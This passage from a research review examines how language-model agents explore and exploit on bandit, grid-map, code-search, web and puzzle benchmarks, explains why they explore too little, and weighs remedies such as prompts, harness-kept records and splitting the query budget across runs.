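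A larger budget mostly went to waste on the hill task, but less so on the other two. GPT-5's score on the tree task rose from 0.58 to 0.77 as its budget grew from 36 to 60 queries. The tree's layout may partly explain this gain, because an agent with 60 queries can follow a 40-node trap branch to its end and still have 20 left, enough to complete a good branch. On the logic task, GPT-5 gained 0.10 from 12 extra queries and the baseline gained 0.07. The same researchers got better scores from an unchanged budget by splitting it among independent runs or by summarizing the history at intervals.

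### Detecting exploration errors from moves alone

You can't tell from a low score alone whether an agent failed to find what it needed or failed to use what it had found. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) devised a way to distinguish these failures using only the agent's moves, without access to its reasoning, in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*.

The agent walks around a grid one cell at a time. In each cell it learns which directions are open and whether the cell contains a step of a larger task. Some steps have prerequisites, so the agent may find a step, leave to complete others, and come back. The episode succeeds when the agent completes the final step. The steps have random names such as "D7UX", so the model can't guess their order or location.

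At each move, the method identifies which destinations would be useful. A step is "pending" if the agent has found its location and met its prerequisites but has not yet completed it.

| Situation | Useful destinations | A wasted move counts as |
|---|---|---|
| No step is pending | Reachable cells the agent has not visited | An exploration error |
| The final step is pending | The cell of the final step | An exploitation error |
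| Only other steps are pending, and no unvisited cells remain | The cells of those steps | An exploitation error |
| Only other steps are pending, and unvisited cells remain | Both kinds of cell | An error of both types |

A move is wasted if it neither enters a useful destination nor brings the agent closer to one. This rule alone is too lenient when there are several destinations. An agent in a corridor with an unvisited cell at each end could walk back and forth forever without a move being counted as wasted, because every move brings it closer to one of the ends.

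Park and colleagues therefore add a "stale score", which covers the moves since the agent last entered a new cell or completed a step:

S = c + e + n

Here c is the number of closed loops in the agent's path, e counts each use of a passage between two cells after the second use, and n counts each visit to a cell after the second visit. If there are several useful destinations, a move that raises S is an error even if it brings the agent closer to one of them. Suppose the agent starts in the middle of a familiar corridor, steps up, steps back, steps down and steps back. The last move is its third visit to the middle cell, so it is the first error. The allowance of two comes from classical results on exploring unknown networks, where a good explorer never needs to use any passage more than twice.

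The rule counts a move as an error only if no reasonable strategy would include it, so an agent can search in a poor order and still have a low error rate.

### Exploration errors and success

Park and colleagues tested 13 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The exploration error rate (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for nearly all the variation in success across models (R squared = 0.947), while the exploitation error rate accounted for almost none (R squared = 0.006). R squared runs from 0, for no straight-line relationship, to 1, for a perfect one.

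Part of this contrast follows from the design. As the researchers point out, poor exploration directly blocks success because an agent can't complete steps it has never found. Failure can also raise the measured error rate, because a successful agent stops, while an unsuccessful one keeps walking until its budget runs out and has more opportunities to go in circles. The correlation does not show how much success would rise if a model made fewer exploration errors.

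An exploration error here also differs from the early commitment that causes suffix failures on bandit tasks. If no step is pending, the agent has nothing to exploit, so it can't be neglecting exploration in favor of an attractive option. It errs by revisiting old cells when it should be reaching new ones. Poor memory for the map could easily cause this. A harness that listed the visited and unvisited cells, all of which the agent could have worked out from its history, cut GPT-4.1's exploration error from 0.297 to 0.053.

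The move limit was also generous, at three moves for every open cell on the map. An agent that follows each path to its end and then backtracks can visit every cell in fewer than two moves per cell, which leaves the remaining moves for returning to unfinished steps. To succeed, an agent mainly had to avoid going in circles, which the weaker models often failed to do. Over 27 episodes each, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 63% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in 52%.

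Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a success rate of 100%, but they explored differently. For the first half of an episode, the two models spent similar shares of their moves on exploration. After that, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept entering new cells on its way to a goal, while Opus 4.6 tended to go straight there through cells it had already visited. In one example, Opus 4.6 had two routes of equal length and avoided the one through unvisited cells, so it missed information it could have gained without extra moves. The choice made no difference to success on these maps, but it could on a task where a better option might lie off the known route.

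Meaningful names also changed the models' behavior. In a smaller test with 20 episodes per condition, the researchers replaced the random codes with the ingredients and stages of a pasta dish. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45%, and its exploration error fell. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's success rate stayed at 25%, and its exploration error rose. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a semantic prior, an expectation a model takes from a name or setting, can either guide a search or narrow it.

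### Finding the right document

Grid maps let a model use almost nothing it knows about the world. *You Know What I Mean* (Fuchs, Katz and Goldberg, 2026) tested search in a more ordinary setting. Its benchmark, RepoRef, has 400 conversations between software developers, each with a vague reference such as "the pull request I opened". The agent has to find the exact item on GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code. It has 22 tools for searching and reading, and in the main experiment it could make at most ten tool calls.

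Gemini 3 Flash found the right item in 67% of cases, the highest rate. Claude Opus 4.7, running in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, reached 63%, and five other capable models scored between 49% and 60%. These seven agents had much more trouble bringing up the right item in a search than recognizing it. In 70% to 92% of their failures, it never appeared in any search result. When it did appear, most of the agents chose it about 90% of the time.

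The reported share of failures in which the model never found the right item may be too high, at least for Grok 4.1. It gave the right answer in 54% of cases, but the researchers counted the right item as appearing in only 38.5% of its runs, so their count evidently misses some ways of reaching an item.

Several agents made little further progress after the first few calls, while Gemini 3 Flash kept finding correct items until the tenth. On a subset of 280 conversations, Gemini succeeded in 23% of cases with a limit of one call, 64% with six calls, and 74% with 16. Raising the limit helped it much more than it helped most models on the hill task. However, Gemini's successful runs used about six more calls than the most efficient successful run on the same conversation.

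Opus 4.7 used fewer than four of its ten calls on average. Its success rate was only four points below Gemini's, a gap that chance could explain. On the hardest cases, references to individual code changes, it succeeded 47% of the time and Gemini 21%, so good aim can make up for a short search. Fuchs and colleagues define the task as finding the item with as few calls as possible, so stopping early isn't always a mistake. But Opus 4.7 left most of its calls unused while failing more than a third of the time, and in 80% of those failures the right item had not surfaced.

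### Look-alikes on the web

Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, directly varied the need for exploration. They built ten working imitations of websites, including a shop, a mail program and a job board, and wrote 1,800 tasks for them. Many tasks included distractors that matched the target on the results page, such as by having the same title and price. These distractors differed from the target only in a detail, such as the seller, that the agent could see by opening the item's page.

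The table shows how often each agent identified the right item before taking its final action. The Claude agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the OpenAI agent used GPT-5.4.

| Agent | One distractor | Three distractors | Share of success lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude agent | 98.7% | 89.8% | 9% |
| OpenAI agent | 93.6% | 83.5% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 78.2% | 51.4% | 34% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 53.8% | 37.3% | 31% |
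| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 43.6% | 32.3% | 26% |
| Fara-7B | 64.1% | 32.8% | 49% |

An agent that found the look-alike pages and guessed among them would be right 50% of the time with one distractor and 25% of the time with three. The three small agents at the bottom of the table scored close to those rates. The Claude and OpenAI agents must usually have opened the pages and compared them. With one distractor, the top two agents and Qwen3.5-122B scored within about 20 points of each other, but with three distractors, the Claude agent and Qwen3.5-122B were 38 points apart. A large difference in exploration may therefore not show up on an easy test.

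Chung and colleagues also compared successful and failed runs on the same task up to the point where they diverged. In some failed runs, the agent took its final action at a point where a successful agent was still gathering evidence. It most often skipped opening an item's page and moving to another part of the site. The strongest agents also ended some runs too early, but they rarely skipped the search itself (1% to 3% of these cases, compared with 10% to 16% for the small agents). They searched for candidates but sometimes chose one before checking it properly.

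### When a longer search brings little

An agent that keeps searching can still fail if it looks in the wrong places. *DataClawBench* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 492 questions about companies, industries and government policies. The models had about two million records to search and no guide to which ones mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 63.4% of the questions correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 45.8% and GPT-5.4 23.4%.

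The researchers also measured what share of the necessary intermediate results each model had reached in its failed runs. GPT-5.4 and two other models stopped early, after 12 to 19 rounds of model output and tool results, and had reached about 18% to 20%. Four models that continued for 32 to 42 rounds reached 22% to 34%. Opus 4.6 reached about 45% with relatively few rounds. Models that searched longer tended to make somewhat more progress, but Opus 4.6 made far more progress per round. It seems to be better at choosing where to look and at making sense of messy data.

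### Why the studies disagree about the best models

The same model can appear to explore very well on one task and very poorly on another. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved every grid map, but they scored 0.25% and 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games without instructions, when the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026. The scores come from *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, an article on the AI news site The Decoder.

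Scoring explains part of the difference. On the grid maps, an agent that used its whole budget got the same credit as one that went straight to the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, treats intelligence as efficiency and counts how many actions an agent needs in an environment it has never seen. For each completed level, the score is

(human actions / agent actions)²

with a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. An agent that takes three times as many actions as this player earns 11% for the level, and one that takes five times as many earns 4%. According to The Decoder, the foundation planned to stop agents at five times the human count. A score below 1% therefore can't come from inefficiency alone. The models must have failed to complete most levels.

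The form of the task accounts for more of the difference. The games require a model to read a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and discover both the rules and the goal, while the grid maps describe each position in words and state the goal. *DiG-bench* (2026) tested the effect of this by rewriting five of the games as closely as possible, using short strings of text instead of images. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of the rewritten games. It took a mean of 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people, although the medians were almost equal at 24 and 23. Part of the original failure was therefore a difficulty with visual and spatial reasoning, which someone looking only at the score could easily mistake for weak exploration. The rewriting may also have made some puzzles easier, since some of their logic was spatial.

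Performance also depends on reasoning, including whether the harness keeps it between actions. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results from July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action, and 38.3% when OpenAI's own software kept the reasoning and summarized older text. A model that loses its reasoning has to work out again what it was testing and why. On the hill and tree tasks, GPT-5 at minimal effort had little such reasoning to begin with.

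The search studies described above all used earlier models, and models have changed quickly, so the studies' scores are weak evidence of how well the best current models can explore. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% in September 2026 with the foundation's standard harness, which lets a model carry notes forward. With an adapter for OpenAI's own interface, the same model reached 99.9%, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). Under the scoring rule, a score that high requires completing almost every level in about as few actions as a good human player.

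Some of this progress may be specific to the format of the games. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, nearly four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* also reports that Opus 5 had a much smaller lead over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. Opus 5 scored lower than Opus 4.8 on a Witness game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

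ARC-AGI-3 and the hill task also reward opposite behavior once an agent has found something that works. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, every further action lowers the score, so the agent should finish the level by the first efficient route it finds. On the hill task, an agent that has found a peak of height 5 should keep looking, because there may be a peak of height 20 elsewhere. A near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model can explore when it has no solution yet, but it is much weaker evidence that the model would keep exploring after finding an acceptable one.

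## Experiments on why models explore too little

A model can settle on an option too early for several reasons. It might rely more on an option's name than on its results, fail to act on its own calculations, copy its earlier actions, or choose too rigidly. A low score on a bandit or search task doesn't show which of these is the cause, so some experiments try to separate them by changing one part of the task at a time or by examining the network's internals.

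### Expectations from option names

*Semantic Bandits* kept a bandit task fixed and changed only the names of the arms. The three arms had average rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and the model had ten turns. In the main results the rewards had no noise, so one try revealed an arm's exact value. The names were meaningless codes such as "f4tjo5", words of praise or criticism, rank labels such as "Highest Reward", or descriptions such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert". In the helpful version the names matched the rewards, and in the misleading version the best and worst arms swapped names.

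The study scales regret so that 0 means choosing the best arm every time and 1 means choosing the worst every time. Trying each arm once and then staying with the best loses 0 + 25 + 50 = 75 of a possible 500 points, for a regret of 0.15, which is also UCB's score. A model can do better only by skipping an arm.

The table gives regret on a version of the task in which the model recommends one of three items of clothing. The second-to-last column gives results with a warning that names may mislead, and the last column gives results with both that warning and an instruction to explore.

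| Model | Meaningless codes | Helpful ranks | Misleading ranks | With warning | With warning and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.23 |

When the labels ranked the items misleadingly, OLMo chose the worst item, labeled "Highest Reward", on every turn of all ten runs, and received 25 points each time. Qwen did almost as badly, although it had explored well when the same items were labeled with meaningless codes.

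Gemini mostly ignored the rank labels, but names that drew on everyday knowledge misled it. When the items had ordinary clothing names, swapping the best and worst raised its regret from 0.07 to 0.56. In one run with a shopper in a cold climate, a flannel shirt had given a reward of 25 and a T-shirt 50, while an untried tank top would have given 75. In its written reasoning, Gemini weighed exploration against exploitation and rejected the tank top as unsuitable for cold weather. It later returned to the flannel shirt.

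Trusting names is often sensible, and it kept Qwen and OLMo from trying poor arms when the ranks were right. But Qwen's regret was 0.01 with helpful ranks and 0.90 with misleading ones, so its approach beats UCB's 0.15 only if the ranks are right at least 84% of the time. In a longer game they would have to be right even more often, because trying each arm once adds the same total regret however long the game lasts, while staying with a bad arm adds more every round.

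OLMo tried an average of only 1.2 of the three items even when they had meaningless codes, so names can't fully explain its weak exploration. The comparison between models is uneven because the researchers limited Qwen and OLMo to 150 tokens of reasoning per turn and set no limit for Gemini. Gemini was also more affected by rank labels on a larger task. With five arms in a plain bandit setting, misleading ranks raised its regret to 0.60, compared with 0.27 for three arms.

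The sign of the reward also affected how much the models explored. Subtracting 100 from every reward turns 75, 50 and 25 into −25, −50 and −75, which changes neither the best arm nor the gaps between arms. Yet OLMo's regret with misleading ranks fell from 1.00 to 0.38, and Qwen went from trying 1.3 arms on average to trying all three. In a separate test, the researchers forced the first choice and varied its reward from −2 to 2. Qwen and OLMo were much more likely to switch arms after a reward below zero. They behaved somewhat like the version of Greedy that starts with a guess for every arm and leaves an arm only when its results fall below that guess. Treating zero as neutral is reasonable when the scale is unknown, but it leads a model to settle for any positive reward.

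The warning alone cut Gemini's regret with misleading clothing names from 0.56 to 0.18, but it barely helped OLMo with ranks and raised Qwen's regret from 0.28 to 0.45 on a farming version with misleading descriptions. Adding "Make sure to explore" led the models to try nearly every arm, which is enough when one try reveals an arm's value. When rewards are noisy, a model also has to decide when to return to an arm that did badly. In the 2024 bandit experiments, a hint to explore did not by itself prevent GPT-4's suffix failures.

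### Knowing the right action without taking it

Models may explore too little because they don't know how. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues tested this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), using Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The models played bandit games with ten colored buttons and 50 rounds. With written reasoning, the two larger models tried about 65% of the buttons and the smallest tried 40%. Without it, all three tried only about 25%. They tried few new buttons after the first ten rounds. Labels mattered here too, since the largest model tried almost 90% of the buttons when they had numbers instead of colors.

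To separate knowledge from action, the researchers asked the 27-billion-parameter model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each button's score, and choose accordingly. They counted the reasoning as correct if the button with the highest calculated score was the one that UCB would choose. The reasoning was correct in 87% of cases. Even so, the model took the greedy action 58% of the time and the optimal one 21%. (The paper gives slightly different figures elsewhere, with 89% correct reasoning and 64% greedy actions.)

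This test uses "greedy" in an unusual sense, to mean choosing the button with the highest UCB score among those already tried. Once the model has tried every button, that is also the best choice overall, so the researchers count it as optimal. A greedy action can therefore follow correct reasoning only while some buttons remain untried. UCB gives untried buttons an infinite score, so in these cases the model repeatedly passed over buttons that its own calculation ranked first.

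In one example from the paper, after four presses of the blue button and seven of the green, the model correctly calculated their scores as 1.17 and 1.47 and gave all the other buttons an infinite score. It then contradicted this calculation by writing that green had the highest score and that it would explore the other buttons later, and it chose green. The scoring method counts this reasoning as correct knowledge, so at least some of the gap between knowing and doing is an error in the last step of the reasoning.

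In a more direct test, the model had to try every button once. The 27-billion-parameter model then came close to UCB, which suggests that its main weakness was in collecting evidence. Other models have more trouble using what they find. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) splits regret into exploration loss and exploitation loss. Of its 11 models, only Mistral Large, o1-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro had a smaller exploration loss than random choice. In one setting, Mistral Large had an exploration loss of 0.07 and an exploitation loss of 0.26.

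Exploring too little doesn't always hurt performance in a short game. With 20 buttons, the two larger Gemma models had lower regret than UCB after 50 rounds, because UCB has to spend the first 20 rounds trying each button once. Schmied and colleagues attribute this result to the short games.

### Copying earlier actions

A model may also repeat an action because the action appears in its prompt. Schmied and colleagues built histories of random choices, repeated the last action up to 100 more times, and measured how likely the model was to choose each action next. The smallest Gemma model chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, even though another action in the history had given higher rewards. The largest did so only 14% of the time, but it was still greedy and tended to choose the action that looked best.

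Gumaan found that small models became much more likely to repeat a failed tool call once the call and its error message were in the transcript. To find the cause, Gumaan kept the failed call but replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgment. This produced 83% of the increase, so most of the effect came from the text of the call. A more detailed error message, which named the argument the model should have used, made no measurable difference. A message that quoted the failed call made repetition slightly more likely.

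When the models were asked to repair a program, real Python error messages made them slightly less likely to repeat the faulty code, but their tendency to copy was far stronger than this effect.

Larger models copied the failed call less. Within the SmolLM2 family, the probability of choosing it from four candidates was 0.88 for the 135-million-parameter model and 0.48 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. By a straight-line projection, the effect would disappear at around 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that figure to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion, so Gumaan advises against relying on it.

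Gumaan also let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 tasks, and varied how the harness handled failed calls.

| Harness | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failed call | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and its error message | 31% | 42% |
| Also tells the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| Deletes the failed attempt | 80% | 33% |
| Replaces the call with a short description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
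| Prevents the model from writing the same call again | 8% | 42% |

Deleting the failure from the prompt made the model repeat calls far more often. Deletion returned the prompt to its earlier state, and because the model ran without randomness, it made the same choice again. Some randomness in the output would weaken this effect. The instruction not to repeat calls had no clear effect on repetition. The model solved four more tasks with the instruction, but the experiment doesn't identify why.

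Blocking repeated calls made the model try other actions, but the model didn't solve more tasks. Many of its failures had other causes, and 18% of its actions were ordinary prose where the harness required a tool call. A model this small gains little from trying different actions if it can't produce a good one.

Copying might also contribute to early commitment on bandit tasks, where a raw history repeats the name of a favored arm many times. A summary removes most of that repetition, which may partly explain why it made GPT-4 choose the best-looking arm much more often in the 2024 experiments. Better arithmetic could also explain that change.

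### What reinforcement learning changed

Schmied and colleagues trained the two smaller Gemma models with reinforcement learning, using rewards from the bandit games. Regret fell for both. During training, the share of buttons that the smallest model tried in ten-button games fell and then rose, ending about 12 percentage points above its starting level.

Training also reduced copying in the smallest model. In histories with at most ten repetitions, the model chose the most frequent action 35% of the time, down from 70% before training, but it still tended to copy after many repetitions. According to the paper's abstract, training also narrowed the gap between knowing and doing, but the measurements of that gap come from the largest model before any such training.

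The reward and the amount of reasoning both affected how much the model learned. Giving the model an extra point for each new button it tried in a game raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. Raising the reasoning limit from 256 to 512 tokens brought the smallest model to the level of the trained 9-billion-parameter model. Without written reasoning, training barely brought the smallest model up to the level it had reached with reasoning and no training.

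Training the same model to imitate UCB worked better, bringing its regret close to UCB's. A two-billion-parameter model can therefore learn to explore well on these tasks, so its original behavior reflects its earlier training rather than a limit of its size. As with other training methods, the improvement may not carry over to very different tasks.

### Rigid choice and sampling randomness

Wang and colleagues tried to explain the rigid behavior of DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 by fitting a simple learning model to their choices in the two-arm games. After each round, the fitted model updates its estimate for the chosen arm:

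new estimate = old estimate + A × (reward − old estimate)

It then chooses arm Y with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−τ × (estimate for Y − estimate for X)))

The learning rate A, between 0 and 1, determines how far each result moves the estimate. The parameter τ measures how deterministic the choices are. At τ = 0, both arms are equally likely to be chosen, and when τ is large, the arm with the higher estimate is chosen almost every time.

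When both arms gave a reward with probability 0.25, the typical fitted learning rates were low, between 0.09 and 0.22. Choice determinism was about 4.998 or higher in every condition, just below the limit of 5 that the researchers set. They conclude that the language models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically, so an early chance event becomes a fixed preference.

A low learning rate is not necessarily a fault. For arms that never change, the ideal estimate is the plain average of past results, and after ten tries each new result should move that average by less than a tenth of the difference between the two. The determinism is stronger evidence of a fault, but the limit of 5 makes it hard to interpret.

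Suppose a player has settled on one arm, estimates its value at close to the true 0.25, and estimates the other arm's value at 0. At τ = 5, the formula gives the player about a 22% chance of choosing the neglected arm. At temperature 0, the language models switched far less often than the fitted model allows, even after unrewarded choices. A higher limit on τ might fix this. The language models may also tend to repeat their last choice whatever its result, which would resemble the copying in Gumaan's experiments. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their learning model may be the wrong one, and suggest adding such a tendency. Because answers were limited to one token, the experiments also don't show how the same language models would choose after reasoning.

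Raising the temperature didn't produce useful exploration because the added randomness doesn't depend on how uncertain the model is about each arm. For example, if a model gives one arm a probability of 0.999 and the other 0.001 at temperature 1, the second arm's probability rises to about 3% at temperature 2, whether the model has tried that arm once or a thousand times. In the game with one clearly better arm, Gemini at the highest temperature left an arm after 32% of its rewarded choices. About 2% of its answers there were invalid, so some of the apparent variety was formatting errors.

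### Early commitment inside the network

Another possible explanation for weak exploration is the order in which a network processes information. Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, studied Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine elements to discover new ones, out of 720 in total. Only 3,452 of 259,560 possible combinations produce anything, so random attempts soon stop working.

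In 500 attempts, people discovered 42 elements on average, and GPT-4o discovered 35. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 discovered 25, and the 8-billion-parameter version discovered 9. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 discovered 177, while DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, came close to the human average.

The researchers compared two reasons for choosing an element: uncertainty, which is higher for elements the player has rarely used, and "empowerment", an element's potential to lead to further discoveries. For example, "human" leads to 83 new elements, while "alien" leads to one. People used both reasons. The models without built-in reasoning gave almost no weight to empowerment, while o1 gave it more weight than people did. Higher temperatures led the other models to try more new combinations, but most of these failed, and the weight on empowerment didn't change. These models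 therefore explored poorly more because they misjudged which new combinations were promising than because they avoided trying them.

To find out why, Pan and colleagues examined the larger Llama model, which processes text through 80 layers in sequence. They trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break down each layer's activity into separate units, then looked for the units that best matched uncertainty, empowerment and the model's choices. The best match for choices was in layer 1, for uncertainty in layer 2 (a correlation of 0.73), and for empowerment in layer 72 (0.55). They suggest that the model may make its choice before it has processed empowerment.

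They then switched off individual units. Without the empowerment unit, the model gave empowerment even less weight. Without the uncertainty unit, most of its moves became invalid, so the researchers couldn't analyze its strategy. Strengthening the units did not improve performance.

These results only weakly support the idea that the model decides too early. Activity in layer 1 can predict a choice without determining it, for example if it reflects how often an element appears in the history. The model produces its answer only after the last layer, so information from layer 72 can still affect it. The first switching-off test shows that it does, because removing the empowerment unit changed the model's behavior. The second test can't show that uncertainty drives the choice, since the damage went well beyond exploration. Pan and colleagues say the underlying cause remains unclear.

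o1's success fits the account, because a reasoning model can write out its considerations and process them again before choosing. But o1 was also trained differently from GPT-4o, and the researchers could not examine its layers. It might also have memorized some of the game's recipes during training. GPT-4o's average rose from 35 to 43, about the human level, when a prompt asked it to reason step by step, check past attempts and look for promising elements, but with so few runs the gain could be chance.

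More thinking doesn't always lead to more exploration. Increasing reasoning effort had mixed effects in the button-testing game and the search tasks. Gemini also reasoned explicitly about exploration and still didn't try the tank top, so extra thinking can strengthen a mistaken expectation as well as correct it.

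## Experiments that make models explore more

Testing remedies for weak exploration also helps to explain it. If adding one sentence to the prompt makes a model explore well, the model already had the ability and the original prompt didn't draw it out. If only changing the weights helps, the model probably lacked the ability. Researchers have tried changing the prompt and the weights, as well as several changes to the software around the model.

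### Telling the model to explore

A simple instruction in the prompt was evidently enough to make GPT-4.1 explore or exploit more. Park and colleagues tested the model with four versions of the prompt for their grid maps. One contained no advice on strategy. The others advised the model to explore by heading for unvisited cells, to exploit by completing steps whose prerequisites it had already met, or to balance the two. GPT-4.1 had its lowest exploration error and its highest success rate with the advice to explore, and its lowest exploitation error with the advice to exploit.

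Advice to explore suits the map tasks, because an agent must find steps in cells it has not yet visited to finish. Results are less consistent on text adventure games, in which the agent types commands and reads descriptions of what happens. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) compared a plain prompt with one that encouraged exploration, using four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The exploration prompt lowered the average score of all four on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, but raised it for three of the four on TextWorldExpress, a set of simpler games. Mistral Small, with 22 billion parameters, lost 5 points on the science tasks and gained 11 on the simpler games.

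A model told to explore must still work out which untried actions are promising and when to stop trying them. That may be why the hint to explore in the 2024 bandit experiments worked for GPT-4 only alongside a summary and written reasoning.

### Keeping a record for the model

A harness can also keep track of some information for the model. The harness that listed visited and unvisited cells on Park and colleagues' grid maps also listed the steps the agent had found, their prerequisites, and which steps were ready to complete. A simple program updated this record after every move, using only observations already in the transcript.

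GPT-4.1 succeeded in 17 of 27 episodes (63.0%) without the record and 25 of 27 (92.6%) with it. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's success rate rose from 51.9% to 88.9%. Successful runs also became about 28% shorter. The record helped with exploitation as well as exploration, since GPT-4.1's exploitation error fell from 0.160 to 0.044.

The gain depends on someone knowing what to record. Unvisited places are easy to identify on a grid map. In a large codebase or a research project, the harness designer would have to decide what counts as unvisited, and a poor choice could hide important options.

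JafariRaviz and colleagues tried a related remedy on their hill, tree and logic tasks. At regular intervals, the harness replaced the transcript with a hand-off note. They tested this only with Qwen2.5-7B, and the scores below are for a budget of 48 queries. On the hill task, the average score rose from 0.33 without notes to 0.45 with two, 0.52 with four and 0.62 with six. Four notes worked best on the other tasks, raising the tree score from 0.71 to 0.82 and the logic score from 0.45 to 0.66. All these scores were still well below those of the simple baselines.

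Those scores come from one puzzle of each kind. Across a wider set of randomly generated puzzles, four notes raised the hill score only from 0.23 to 0.36, while the baseline scored 0.75. More of the gain remained on the tree task (0.66 to 0.81) and the logic task (0.42 to 0.57).

The notes, which the researchers describe as summaries, do more than shorten the history. The hill note contains a sorted list of every point the model has queried and a list of the unexplored gaps with their sizes. It also includes a statement that the model is a new agent taking over from another, and a question about whether the previous agent got stuck at a local peak. The tree note includes advice against automatically continuing along the last path. The improvement could therefore come from the advice, from the clearer layout, or from deleting the model's earlier messages, which it might otherwise copy. The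 experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but adding the same notes without deleting the transcript would be a start.

### Splitting the budget among separate runs

Another remedy divides the budget among several runs that can't see one another, and keeps the best result.

In principle, splitting a fixed query budget across several runs can't beat the best possible single run, and JafariRaviz and colleagues prove this for all three of their tasks. For example, a single agent with 48 queries could make the same queries as four runs of 12, so its best result would be at least as good as the best of the four. It could also use what it learned from the early queries to improve the later ones.

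Real models are not the best possible agents, and they often gain little from the later part of a long run. Let q(x) be the probability that a run succeeds with a share x of the full budget. Splitting that share among p runs helps if at least one of them is more likely to succeed than a single long run:

1 − (1 − q(x/p))^p > q(x)

Suppose q(x) = 0.3 × √x, so quadrupling a run's budget doubles its chance of success. One full run succeeds with probability 0.30. A run with a quarter of the budget succeeds with probability 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15. Four such runs all fail with probability 0.85⁴ = 0.52, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.48.

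The gain from splitting the budget depends on diminishing returns. If success were proportional to the budget, with q(x) = 0.3x, each short run would succeed with probability 0.075 and the four together with probability 0.27, slightly below the 0.3 for one full run. The researchers also prove that for any curve of the form c × x^α, with α between 0 and 1, splitting helps only when a single full run's success probability is below some threshold. For four runs and a square-root curve, that threshold is about 91%.

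The table shows average scores on the original puzzles with 48 queries in total, either in one run or split among four runs.

| Model | Hill, one run | Hill, four runs | Tree, one run | Tree, four runs | Logic, one run | Logic, four runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5-mini, minimal | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
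| GPT-5, minimal | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

The large gains on the tree task are possible even if no run explores well. Three of the six routes are good, and a good branch is exactly 12 nodes long. An agent that picked a route at random and followed one branch for 12 queries would reach the top value half the time. At least one of four such agents would reach it with probability 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.94, for an average score of about 0.95. The models' habit of following a branch to its end is a disadvantage in a single long run, but it does no harm in these short runs.

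Splitting the queries into several runs lowers scores when the runs are too short. On another tree with only 36 queries in total, all ten model configurations scored lower with four runs of nine queries than with one long run, probably because nine queries can't reach the end of a good branch. With 60 queries on the same tree, nine of the ten scored higher with four runs.

GPT-5 gained little from splitting its query budget across several runs on the logic task. With 48 queries in total, four short runs scored lower than one long run on all four logic puzzles tested, though some of the differences were small. A single long run can find the four important switches and then use its remaining queries on the others, whereas each short run has to do both with fewer queries.

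Parallel runs also require a task that the agent can restart and a reliable way to tell which run did best. They suit a search for a good solution better than a bandit task, where every reward counts and a new run would have to gather the same evidence again.

### Supplying the calculations of a bandit algorithm

A harness can give a model the numbers that a good exploration algorithm would use. *EVOLVE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now several generations old. For each arm, the harness calculated the average reward and UCB's exploration bonus and put both in the prompt. The model only had to add the two numbers and choose the arm with the highest total.

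The researchers used 16 ordinary bandit tasks with 5 or 20 arms, and two film recommendation tasks in which the best choice depended on the user. They ranked setups by win rate, the share of comparisons with other setups in which a setup earned statistically significantly more reward. Win rate doesn't show how much more reward one setup earned than another.

| Information in the prompt | Flash, bandits | Pro, bandits | Flash, films | Pro, films |
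|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history | 27.7% | 45.5% | 0.0% | 7.1% |
| Summary of each arm's results | 34.8% | 60.0% | not tested | not tested |
| UCB's averages and bonuses | 32.2% | 59.6% | 46.4% | 64.3% |
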